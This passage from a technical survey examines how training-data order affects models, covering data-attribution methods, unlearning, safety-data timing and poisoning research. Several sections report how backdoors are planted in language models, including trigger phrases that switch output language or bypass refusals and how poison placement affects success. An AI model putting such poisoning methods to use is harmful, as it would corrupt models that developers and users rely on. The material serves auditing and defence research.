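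The closest evidence concerns models that keep learning during a conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) tests attacks in which eleven queries lead up to a final one. By one of the paper's two measures, the attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded 72% of the time with the queries in their original order, 48% with the first eleven in random order and 13% with those eleven reversed. With the model's parameters frozen, the corresponding rates were 59%, 33% and 10%. Most of the sensitivity to order therefore came from the conversation, which the model uses as context for its next answer, not from the order of the training updates.

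### Detectors that retrain on recent data

Gradual attacks on anomaly detectors are an older example of a harmful sequence made of acceptable steps. A network operator trains a detector on normal traffic to raise an alarm when new traffic looks too different. Normal traffic changes over time, so the operator regularly retrains the detector on recent traffic that caused no alarm. In *boiling frog* poisoning, the attacker adds a little more traffic before each retraining, staying below the alarm level, until the detector accepts traffic it would once have flagged.

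Suppose normal traffic is 100 units a week and the detector accepts anything up to 10% above the last level it accepted. An attacker who raises traffic by 8% a week never triggers an alarm. After ten weeks, traffic has reached 216 units, and the detector will accept up to 237. If the same ten weeks of traffic arrived in reverse order, the detector would reject the first nine and accept only the last, at 108 units.

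Order matters here partly because it determines which data the detector trains on. The two sequences contain the same traffic, but the detector adds ten weeks of one to its training data and only one week of the other. The attacker also creates the extra traffic, so this is not an attack on order alone. An operator could catch it by comparing each week with both the previous week and a fixed baseline from before the attack. Legitimate growth would eventually set off the same alarm, and someone would then have to find out where the extra traffic came from.

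## When the same data act differently early and late in training

The order of training data can also affect a model when nobody intended it to. A network learns some distinctions before others, so an example that speeds up learning at one point in the run may slow it down at another. To detect such effects, an auditor needs some record of timing, though sometimes a dated list of the training stages is enough and a full log of the data order is unnecessary.

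### How "dog" first helps and then hinders "sparrow"

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to predict 15 properties of eight living things. The network learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, because they share the properties of animals. The same example hindered learning "sparrow" while the network was separating mammals from birds, because dogs have properties that sparrows lack.

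The *influence* of one example on another is the change in the second one's loss when the first counts for slightly more in training. Classical influence functions calculate this at the end of training and assume a single stable minimum. Lee and colleagues use a version that works at any checkpoint. They take many small, noisy training steps around the checkpoint, record the loss on both examples at each resulting setting of the parameters, and compute

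influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the two losses. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the losses tend to rise and fall together. The formula comes from treating settings with lower total loss as more probable. Giving example i more weight makes settings with a low loss on i more probable still. If those settings also tend to have a low loss on j, the average loss on j falls. A negative influence therefore means that i helps the network learn j.

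Early in training, most settings near the checkpoint treat all animals alike, while later most of them separate mammals from birds. Lee and colleagues call such regions *phases* and split the covariance into two parts:

Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) = average covariance within the phases + p(1 − p) × d_i × d_j

Here p is the share of the probability in the new phase, and d_i and d_j are the changes in average loss between the old phase and the new one on the two examples. Suppose dog and sparrow have a covariance of 0.01 within both phases, and the new phase has a loss 0.4 lower on dog but 0.2 higher on sparrow. With a tenth of the probability in the new phase, the between-phase part is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.4) × 0.2 = −0.0072, so the total is still positive and training on dog helps with sparrow. When the probability is split evenly between the phases, the between-phase part is −0.02 and the total is −0.01, so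 training on dog makes sparrow worse.

The between-phase part is largest when the two phases are evenly split and vanishes once the switch is complete, so influence can peak during a transition. A reversal can also outlast the transition if the covariance within the new phase has the opposite sign from that within the old one.

Retraining supported these predictions. The researchers trained the network for 10,000 epochs with all eight examples in every update, except that they removed dog for 100 epochs. They repeated this, starting the removal at points 200 epochs apart. Removing dog around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about cats the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. For sparrows, the most sensitive period came earlier.

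Any two of these runs use the same batches, 9,900 with dog and 100 without, so a check that ignores order couldn't tell them apart. A list of stages wouldn't help either, because each run is a single stage. An auditor would need a log of the examples in each update, and checkpoints to find out what the network was learning at the time. However, Lee and colleagues measured the loss only while dog was missing, so the experiment doesn't establish a lasting difference. A network this simple may well end up the same no matter when the gap occurs.

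### Brackets and repeated phrases

Lee and colleagues found similar reversals in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, by measuring the influence between types of token. At the very start of training, opening brackets and similar marks helped the model learn closing ones, and vice versa. The two types soon began to interfere with each other as the model learned to tell them apart. Tokens that continue a repeated phrase began to reinforce one another after only 128 steps. This effect grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, in line with earlier research on when Pythia models learn *induction*, the ability to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

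To test causation, the researchers trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. In each run, they made the repeated-phrase tokens count four times as much during one window of 500 steps. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order. Without extra weight, the parts of the network that carry out induction formed around step 7,000. Extra weight in the windows from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form earlier, in some cases at about step 5,000. Extra weight made little difference in the window from step 2,000, and before step 1,500 it delayed induction or prevented it from developing properly.

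The paper appears to report only one run per window. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes near the start of training can affect a whole run, so chance may explain some of the early failures. An auditor could tell these runs apart with a record of the loss weights over time, accurate to a few hundred steps, without knowing the position of every example.

### Poisoned data at different points in the run

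If a model's sensitivity to its data changes during training, poisoning might work better at some points than at others. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found little sign of this in pretraining. Its main result is that 250 poisoned documents, scattered at random, could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

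To vary the timing, the researchers resumed training Pythia-6.9B from checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run, with the original optimizer state. Their poisoned texts switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. With the same low learning rate at all three checkpoints, the attack worked well after four fully poisoned batches. With each checkpoint's original rate, it needed roughly as many batches, though the results at step 35,000 were noisier.

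This is good evidence against a large timing effect on how quickly the model learns the backdoor. But four batches contain 4,096 sequences, so the test could miss small differences. The test also doesn't show whether a backdoor planted early would survive. One planted at step 35,000 would have to last through another 108,000 clean batches. When the researchers poisoned the last checkpoint with five batches, further clean training slowly weakened the attack.

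The researchers also varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch came (every step, every second step or every fifth). The spacing of these batches hardly mattered, and for a given share, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on so far.

When poisoned sequences made up a larger share of each batch, the attack required more of them to succeed equally often. About 1,000 poisoned sequences are spread over ten batches if they make up 10% of each, but over only two if they make up 50%. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. An auditor could detect such differences in density from a list of which examples shared a batch, without knowing the order of the batches.

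Packing may also affect how long a backdoor lasts. The backdoor's success rate reached almost 100% in three of the mixtures, then fell at different speeds during at least 1,700 steps of clean training. In one mixture it fell faster than in another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause.

Position mattered more in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They put the poisoned examples, along with an equal number of refusals, at the start of the data, at the end, or throughout. Spreading them throughout worked best. Putting 100 or more poisoned examples at the end also worked well when the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate fell steadily during the run, poisoned examples at the end had little effect because the last updates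 were so small.

The effect of poison at the start mostly faded during the clean training that followed, so it is surprising that the 20-example attack worked at the start and not at the end. The researchers suspect that the clean examples somehow made the backdoor harder to learn. In support of this, an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples when less clean fine-tuning came before it. A dated list of datasets would show where the poison was only if the poison was a separate dataset. If an attacker hid it in a larger dataset, the auditor would need to know the positions of individual examples and which ones to look for.

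The damage from poisoned text can change during training even when the poison is spread evenly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained with and without corrupted text. They measured damage as the relative rise in *perplexity* on clean data. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts text. The rise was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share of the training data. Doubling the poison doubles the damage if a is 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 if a is 1.5. Both C and a drifted during the training of a 774-million-parameter model, and both varied with model size.

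Halder and colleagues never moved the poisoned data to a different part of the training run, so their result is not an order effect. To estimate the damage from a known share of poisoned data, an auditor would need the model's size and the length of its training, but not the order of the data.

### Safety data added early or late

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. The safety material included harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers, examples of refusals, and harmful passages marked with a special tag. They introduced it at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text rated as safe.

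The researchers tested the models with ordinary text generation and with SafeBeam, a method that develops ten continuations at once and discards those most likely to lead to the tag. The table shows the starting point that gave the safest results.

| Test | Ordinary generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
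| Against automatically optimized jailbreak prompts | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Timing made little difference to general ability. Average benchmark scores were 37.2% with safety material from the start of training, 36.7% with it from the 20% mark, 35.6% with it from the 60% mark and 36.1% without it. The main exception was a trivia test, with scores of 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0% in the same order.

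*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes this study as finding that earlier safety interventions make models more robust. That summary fits most of the SafeBeam results but not the results with ordinary generation. The paper also cites two other 2026 studies in which early exposure to data improved a model's adaptation to a specialist field and its resistance to later fine-tuning.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. A model that gets safety material from the start trains with it for 600 billion tokens, while one that gets it from the 60% mark trains with it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more material didn't consistently make the models safer. That rules out more always being better, but a moderate amount could still be best no matter when the model gets it. A fairer test would use the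 same safety examples in every run and change only when they appear.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to this. It added the same 500 million tokens of synthetic text, meant to make models better or worse aligned, either during the last 9% of base-model training or in the final 1%. Adding the text later changed the base models' rate of misaligned answers more. But the final 1% also included 500 million tokens repeated from the previous stage, so the two runs didn't use exactly the same data. Testing a base model straight after this training also favours the most recent material.

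In both studies, a list of stages would reveal the difference if it included the data used in each stage. Calendar dates alone, such as the dates of first use that California's law requires, would be less helpful because an auditor would need to convert them into shares of the training run.

### Deleting data from models with different histories

An order effect may become visible only when a developer changes the model again. In *machine unlearning*, the developer tries to remove the influence of particular training data, for instance after a privacy request, without training a new model. Ideally, the result would behave like a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that common methods can't guarantee this for models trained in stages.

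*Local* unlearning methods use only the model and the data to be forgotten. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on those data. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, the example to forget is the number 0, and the loss is half the squared difference between the two. Training in two different orders has produced models with w at 1.0 and 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each ascent step multiplies w by 1.1, so the gap between the models also grows by 10% a step, from 0.1 to about 11.7 after 50 steps.

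Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. After enough steps, the gap between the two models' predictions grows at least exponentially, so they can't both stay close to the same retrained model. One objection is that retraining could also follow either order, so each model might have its own correct target.

Their experiments with language models avoid this problem. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They kept the first three in a fixed order and varied whether the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. Without that stage, all four versions have the same training history, so there is only one correct target. They then used identical procedures on each version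 to remove the effects of the refusal training.

The table gives results for gradient ascent. Forgetting is the fall in the average log-probability of the original refusal and 20 paraphrases, so a negative number means refusals became more likely.

| Position of the refusal stage | Forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B | Forgetting, Qwen2.5-14B | Change in mathematics accuracy, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
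| First | 14.9 | 0.12 | +5.9 points |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.37 | −7.5 points |
| Third | 8.2 | 2.70 | −22.5 points |
| Last | 2.9 | −0.86 | +0.7 points |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusal stage came last, although the size of the effect varied widely. Apart from that, the best position differed from model to model, so an auditor who knew the order still couldn't predict the outcome with much confidence.

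In two of the Llama models, versions made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged once it began. Testing the finished models on the same prompts would therefore have missed the difference in their training histories. A list of training stages would have revealed it, even without the order of examples within each stage.

Order also affected how thoroughly unlearning removed a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers. They trained on the three responses in all six orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the harmful wordings. With four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. With the other two, both harmful answers became less likely than the refusal. A developer who tested only the targeted wording would have wrongly concluded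 that unlearning had removed the harmful answer from all six models.

These results don't cover methods that also use the retained data or prepare for deletion during training. Such methods can use information that the model alone may lack. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, a program that stores only the largest number in its data will store 9 whether it was given 2, 5 and 9 or 2, 7 and 9. If someone then deletes the 9, the correct answer is 5 for the first dataset and 7 for the second, but the program has stored neither number.

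A developer with a list of stages and saved checkpoints can avoid the problem by going back to the checkpoint from before the unwanted data and repeating the later stages. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, this would have been easiest when the refusal stage came last, because the checkpoint from just before that stage is already the model that retraining would produce. Local unlearning usually worked worst in that same case.

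## What influence scores measure, and which of them respond to order

Yu and colleagues had to train several versions of each model to find out what difference its training history made. Developers rarely have the compute to do that with a large model. *Influence scores* take less compute because they estimate from a single run how much a piece of training data contributed to something the finished model does. Researchers call this *training data attribution*. Its methods measure several different things, and some give an example the same score wherever in the run it appeared.

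### Questions about a single run

Each question compares the actual run with an imagined one. The earlier one-parameter example (losses of ½θ² for A and 2(θ − 1)² for B, a start at θ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1) shows how much the answers can differ. The run now uses A twice, in the order A, B, A, and ends at θ = 0.360.

| Question | Imagined run | Final θ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the model had never trained on A? | B | 0.400 | +0.040 |
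| What if only the first use of A were missing? | B, A | 0.360 | 0 |
| What if only the last use of A were missing? | A, B | 0.400 | +0.040 |
| What if the last use of A moved to the front? | A, A, B | 0.400 | +0.040 |
| What if B and the first A swapped places? | B, A, A | 0.324 | −0.036 |
| What if everything were reshuffled? | Average over all three orders | 0.361 | +0.001 |

Moving, swapping and reshuffling examples keep the multiset the same, so the resulting differences are order effects. Removing examples changes the multiset, so a removal score doesn't measure an order effect, although its value can depend on the order. For example, in a run with only A and B, removing A changes nothing if A comes first but raises the result by 0.04 if A comes second.

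Nearly all the research is about removing either an example from the whole training run or one *occurrence* of it, meaning a single use at a particular step.

### The classical influence function

The oldest method estimates what would happen if the model had never trained on an example. It assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the total loss, where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Giving one example a little extra weight, ε, upsets this balance, and the lowest point moves by −εH⁻¹∇ℓ. Here ∇ℓ is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian of the total loss. If φ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, it changes at the rate

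−∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ

Removing the example takes its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimate for removal has the opposite sign from the estimate for increasing its weight. With one A and one B, the total loss is lowest at θ = 0.8, where A's gradient is 0.8 and the Hessian is 1 + 4 = 5. The formula therefore predicts that removing A will raise the θ that minimizes the loss by 0.8/5 = 0.16. The actual rise is 0.2, because removing A also reduces the Hessian from 5 to 4, which the formula ignores.

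The formula does not include the step at which an example was used in training. Two identical examples have the same gradient at the final parameters, so they get the same score wherever they appeared in training, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*.

In practice, developers apply the formula to a finished model that never reached the lowest point. Order can then affect the scores through the final parameters, but not in a way that tracks the effect of removing data. When the model trains on A and then B, removing A does nothing, but the formula gives A a score of 0.080. When it trains on B and then A, removing A changes the result by 0.04, but the score is slightly lower, at 0.072.

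Ignoring an example's position is reasonable if training runs for long enough. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) traces the effect of a small change in an example's weight through every step of gradient descent. It shows that, under certain conditions, the effect converges to the value given by the classical formula if the parameters settle in a local minimum. A language model that moves on to other data after about one epoch doesn't meet that last condition.

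### Removing one occurrence

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, replaced the imagined perfect minimum with the actual run. Their method, SGD-influence, works as follows:

1. Leave the example's gradient out of the update at step t. The parameters then differ from the original ones by η times that gradient (divided by the batch size).
2. Continue with the original batches. Each batch's gradient is now slightly different because the parameters are different, and the Hessian gives the approximate change. Each later step therefore multiplies the gap by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix.
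3. Multiply the gap at the end of the run by the gradient of φ.

For a run of T steps, numbered from 0 to T − 1, the estimated change in φ is

η_t ∇φᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇ℓ(θ_t)

with the batch size absorbed into the learning rate. If A comes before B, this gives 0.1 × (1 − 0.1 × 4) × 0 = 0 for removing A. If A comes second, it gives 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. Both are exact because the losses are quadratic. For an example that the run uses in several epochs, Hara and colleagues add up the estimates for the separate occurrences.

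The computer has to store the batch, the learning rate and all the parameters at every step. It then works backwards from the last step, which gives scores for all the training examples in one pass.

Hara and colleagues tested this on sets of 200 training examples, few enough that they could retrain the model without each one in turn. They compared the estimated and true rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On three datasets, their method's tau was 0.93 to 0.95 for a simple model with a convex loss, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for the classical formula. For small neural networks, it was 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54.

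They also used the scores to remove harmful pictures from two larger datasets, and the retrained networks made fewer mistakes. Tracing back through only the last epoch worked about as well as through all 20. But in the main test, the retrained networks skipped those pictures only in the last epoch, so that test provides little evidence about influence early in a run.

### Data value embedding

Storing every intermediate version of a large model is impractical. Wang and colleagues made occurrence-level scores more practical to compute by separating out the part that doesn't depend on the test question, which they call the *data value embedding*. It is the formula above without ∇φ. Once it is stored, scoring an occurrence on a new question takes a single dot product with the question's gradient.

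To avoid computing Hessians, they approximate each one by multiplying every example's gradient by itself and adding up the results. The embedding e(z) of an occurrence z then depends only on gradients and on the embeddings of later occurrences y:

e(z) = ηg_z − η Σ (g_y · g_z) e(y)

No batch follows the last one, so its embeddings are η times the gradients, and the earlier embeddings can be computed by working backwards. If B comes before A, A's embedding is 0.04. B's is −0.4 − 0.1 × (0.4 × −4) × 0.04, or about −0.394, compared with a true removal effect of −0.36. The approximation is designed for the loss that language models use, whereas this example uses squared error.

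The sum also shows how later data weaken the influence of earlier data. An early document about quantum computing loses influence if many others on the subject follow it, because their gradients resemble its own and the model would have learned much the same from them.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on a small network trained on handwritten digits, removing an example from either the last epoch or all epochs. In both cases, the scores correlated strongly with the results of retraining. The classical formula gave each example the same score in both cases, and its scores correlated only weakly with those results.

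They then applied the method to Pythia-410M, which they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. To fit the gradients on disk, they compressed them with random projections and treated the network's layers as independent. One graphics card processed 668 examples a second, compared with 42 for an efficient version of the classical method, and both methods needed about 170 gigabytes of storage. The training program has to save the compressed gradients during training, so an auditor can't apply the method to a finished model without repeating the run.

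For a given learning rate, the average influence of a batch was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long period, then rose gradually until the end. When Wang and colleagues selected training data carefully only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, the model did almost as well as with careful selection throughout. This supports the general pattern, although selecting good batches differs from removing single examples.

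### How accurate the removal scores are

The formulas above describe plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train language models with AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW. Leaving out one gradient changes both of the optimizer's running averages, and those changes affect later updates. The new formula tracks the changes in the averages along with the change in the parameters.

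The table shows how closely each formula's ranking of occurrences matched the ranking from actual retraining, measured by rank correlation (1 is a perfect match). All the models were trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
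| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction matters even more for order effects, because Sweeney's results imply that the optimizer's memory usually causes the larger part of them.

After this correction, most of the remaining error comes from treating each step's response as linear. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. Rankings within a batch were almost perfect for occurrences near the end of the run and much less accurate for early ones. The high influence at the start of the Pythia run is therefore the part of the curve that most needs to be confirmed by retraining.

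Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so an auditor could use them to decide which scores to trust.

### Scores for immediate effects

A simpler approach credits each occurrence with the change it made at the time. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, multiplies the example's gradient by the gradient of φ and the learning rate at each step that used the example, then adds up the results. In the run B then A, B gets credit for raising θ by 0.40 and A for lowering it by 0.04, which add up to the final value of 0.36. Removal effects don't add up this way. Removing B would lower the result by only 0.36, because A alone would leave θ at 0.

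TracIn responds to order when it is calculated at every step, because the gradients depend on the parameters at that step. Most people use a version that takes less compute. It calculates gradients for every example at the same few saved checkpoints, regardless of when the model trained on it, so identical examples get identical scores.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same score from game theory. The *Shapley value* divides a group's total gain among its members according to how much each adds, on average, to every possible subgroup. In-Run Data Shapley treats each batch as the group and the change in test loss at that step as the gain, then sums an example's shares over the run. Its simplest form equals TracIn computed at every step. On GPT-2, this form estimated the change in loss per step with an error below 10%, and a second-order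 form did so with an error below 4%. With enough memory, the simplest form barely slows training.

The scores showed that general text contributed most early in pretraining and text related to the test topic contributed most later. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts the method to use the optimizer's actual update directions instead of the raw gradients, but the original shortcut for computing the scores no longer works.

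Immediate scores don't account for anything that happens after the model trains on an example. An early example gets full credit for progress even if later data undo it, and no credit for making later data more useful. Immediate scores therefore miss the cross-terms behind the order effect, which are delayed effects of this kind.

### Following the effect through the whole run

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced an intermediate method, SOURCE, that needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments). It divides the run into segments, such as training stages, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. If the curvature in some direction is σ, a segment of K steps at learning rate η leaves about exp(−ηKσ) of any earlier change in that direction. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate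 of 0.001, almost none of a change remains in a direction with curvature 1, but about 90% remains in a direction with curvature 0.01.

SOURCE can therefore distinguish early stages from late ones, but it doesn't use an example's exact position within a segment. Bae and colleagues estimated an example's average effect over possible batch orders because its effect on a single run may be noisy. That is sensible for choosing future training data, but in an audit of one particular model, the average may hide the effect of the order used to train it.

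By contrast, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the data order, the initial parameters and all other random choices, and computes the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight by working backwards through the entire training run. To save memory, it stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed.

The method was tested by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining with everything else fixed, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, where the best earlier method reached 0.25, and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. Some of that advantage comes from the choice of test, because the earlier methods aim to predict an average over runs rather than the result of a single run.

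MAGIC computes a contribution for each step and then adds them up, so a developer who kept the contributions separate would have a score for every occurrence of an example. Its predictions get worse as the share of removed data grows, because the method extrapolates from tiny changes.

It also requires *smooth* training, in which small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the estimated effects. Many standard training set-ups aren't smooth in this sense. One simple fix is to begin the analysis after the first few hundred steps, but this leaves out the data from the period when Kwok and colleagues found that networks were most easily disturbed.

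The amount of computing is another obstacle, because each test question takes three to five times as much as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by tracing combinations of questions through the run and reconstructing the separate scores. For 500 test pictures, 50 combinations gave a correlation of 0.34 with retraining and 100 gave 0.45, compared with 0.91 for tracing all 500 individually. For a small language model, the figures were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.995. An auditor who wants to check hundreds of behaviours has to accept much less accurate scores or run hundreds of backward passes.

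*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a method for the same problem with a guaranteed error bound. After a longer training process, the method can predict, for any chosen subset of the data, what the model would output if trained without it, to within an error ε. Training, prediction and storage requirements all grow by a factor of roughly 1/ε², or about 100 for an error of 0.1, before logarithmic terms. The proof assumes that training is stable in a certain sense, which Gunn has checked only in a minimal set of experiments with a very small language model.

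The methods differ in whether two identical examples in the same run can get different scores:

| Method | What the score estimates | Different scores for identical examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical influence function | Removing the example, if training had converged | No |
| TracIn with a few checkpoints | Immediate effects at those checkpoints | No |
| SOURCE | Removing the example from a segment, averaged over orders | Only if they are in different segments |
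| TracIn at every step, In-Run Data Shapley | Immediate effects at each use | Yes |
| SGD-influence, data value embedding | Removing one occurrence from this run | Yes |
| MAGIC | Removing the example from this run | Yes |

### What a list of removal scores leaves out

Even a perfect removal score can mislead an auditor who is looking for an order effect. In the six-number example, the rising run was unsafe because w ended at 6.875, above the limit of 6. The falling run used the same batches in reverse order and was safe. The table shows how removing each number would change the final w if the update still divided by the original batch size.

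| Number removed | Rising run (unsafe) | Falling run (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 | +0.94 |
| 4 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| 8 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| 10 | −0.94 | −0.69 |
| 12 | −1.81 | −0.75 |

The scores depend strongly on order, but an auditor who saw only the left-hand column would probably blame 12 and 10, because removing either one makes the rising run safe. The falling run uses both numbers and is safe, so reversing the batches would have solved the problem without removing anything, but the left-hand column doesn't show that.

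Removal scores from a run in one order do not contain enough information to determine the effect of swapping the batches. Suppose A in the earlier run, A then B, had a steeper loss, 1.5θ² instead of 0.5θ². A's gradient at the starting point would still be zero, so the run would still end at 0.40, removing A would still change nothing, and removing B would still lower the result by 0.40. But with B first, the run would end at 0.28 instead of 0.36. The same removal scores are therefore compatible with an order effect of 0.04 or 0.12. The difference comes from A's curvature, which does not affect the run that starts with A. The bracket formula can give the effect of a swap because it includes the curvature of both batches.

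Removal scores don't combine into a score for moving an example either. In the run A, B, A, moving B to the front lowers the result by 0.036. An auditor who treats the move as one removal and one insertion, and estimates each on the original run, gets −0.166, because B is still in its old place when the insertion is estimated. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 doesn't solve this, since the estimate is then −0.0020 and the true change is −0.0004.

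The problem is likely to be worse when an effect depends on the arrangement of many examples. In LeDoux's arithmetic experiment, removing one of the 300,000 pairs would hardly change the stride pattern, so every removal score could be close to zero even though the arrangement determined whether training succeeded. Nobody appears to have computed these scores for that experiment.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another. The effect of a group of documents also isn't the sum of their individual scores. In one study the paper discusses, deleting the 10% of documents with the highest toxicity scores reduced a model's toxicity by no more than 10%.

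### When the model influences its own training data

All these methods assume that removing an example leaves the later data unchanged. But in reinforcement learning, an early update can change what the model trains on later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways of imagining the run without that update. *Replay* keeps the later data the same, while *recollection* lets the model continue without the update and gather new data.

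Suppose a model picks its own practice problems. An update in round 1 directly lowers its final test score by 1 point but raises its chance of picking a hard problem in round 2 from 50% to 80%. A hard problem adds 10 points and an easy one adds 2. If we remove the update and replay the same round 2 problem, the final score rises by 1 point. If we remove it and let the model pick again, the expected gain from round 2 falls from 8.4 points to 6, so the final score falls by 1.4 points on average. The update therefore helps on average, but replaying the same problem makes it look harmful.

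Rege proves that such a reversal can happen in a two-round *bandit*, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. In general, the effect under recollection equals the average effect under replay plus a correction for the shift in what data the model is likely to collect.

No amount of replay can reveal this correction in general. Suppose an auditor knew the probability of every possible continuation of the original run, and how the final model would respond on each one to any change in the update's weight. Rege constructs environments that match in all these respects but give different answers under recollection, because they react differently to a changed model. The original runs contain no information about that reaction.

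Logs are enough in one important case, when the model affects its future data only through its own actions and the developer knows the probability of each action. The developer can then reweight the logged continuations. In the example, continuations with a hard problem get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those with an easy problem get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which gives the correct expected gain of 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 2 = 6 points. The original model must also have had some chance of taking every action that the altered one might take, and the developer must know the update rule and be able to compute the final score from the logged data.

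Reinforcement learning on a fixed list of questions, with a program to mark the responses, could meet these conditions. A teacher that chooses exercises by a fixed rule based only on the student's logged responses could also meet them. But if the teacher also reacts to unlogged test results, the student's parameters affect the later data in an unknown way, and Rege proves that the logs no longer determine the answer.

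Even in the favourable case, the theorem describes what a developer could learn by repeating the run without limit, whereas a single training run supplies only one continuation. The weights also multiply together across rounds, so a few unusual logs can dominate an estimate over a long run.

Replay becomes more accurate as the learning rate gets smaller. For the bandit, Rege shows that the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as neither option becomes almost certain. But the order effect in plain gradient descent shrinks at the same rate, so a gap that is negligible for removal scores could still be as large as the order effect an auditor is looking for.

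A practical compromise is to let the data respond for a limited number of rounds and then keep them fixed. Rege bounds the resulting error in terms of how far the change spreads through the model, how strongly the environment reacts and how much the possible outcomes differ. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) uses a similarly short horizon. It measures the effect of recently collected data on a nearby checkpoint with a TracIn-style score, and doesn't trace the consequences through the rest of the run.

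Swapping two rounds is harder to interpret than removing one. A developer can replay the logged data in another order and measure a real order effect on fixed data. But the model chose its second problem after learning from the first, so the swapped sequence may be one it would never have produced.

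## Measuring order effects by replay, prediction and comparison across steps

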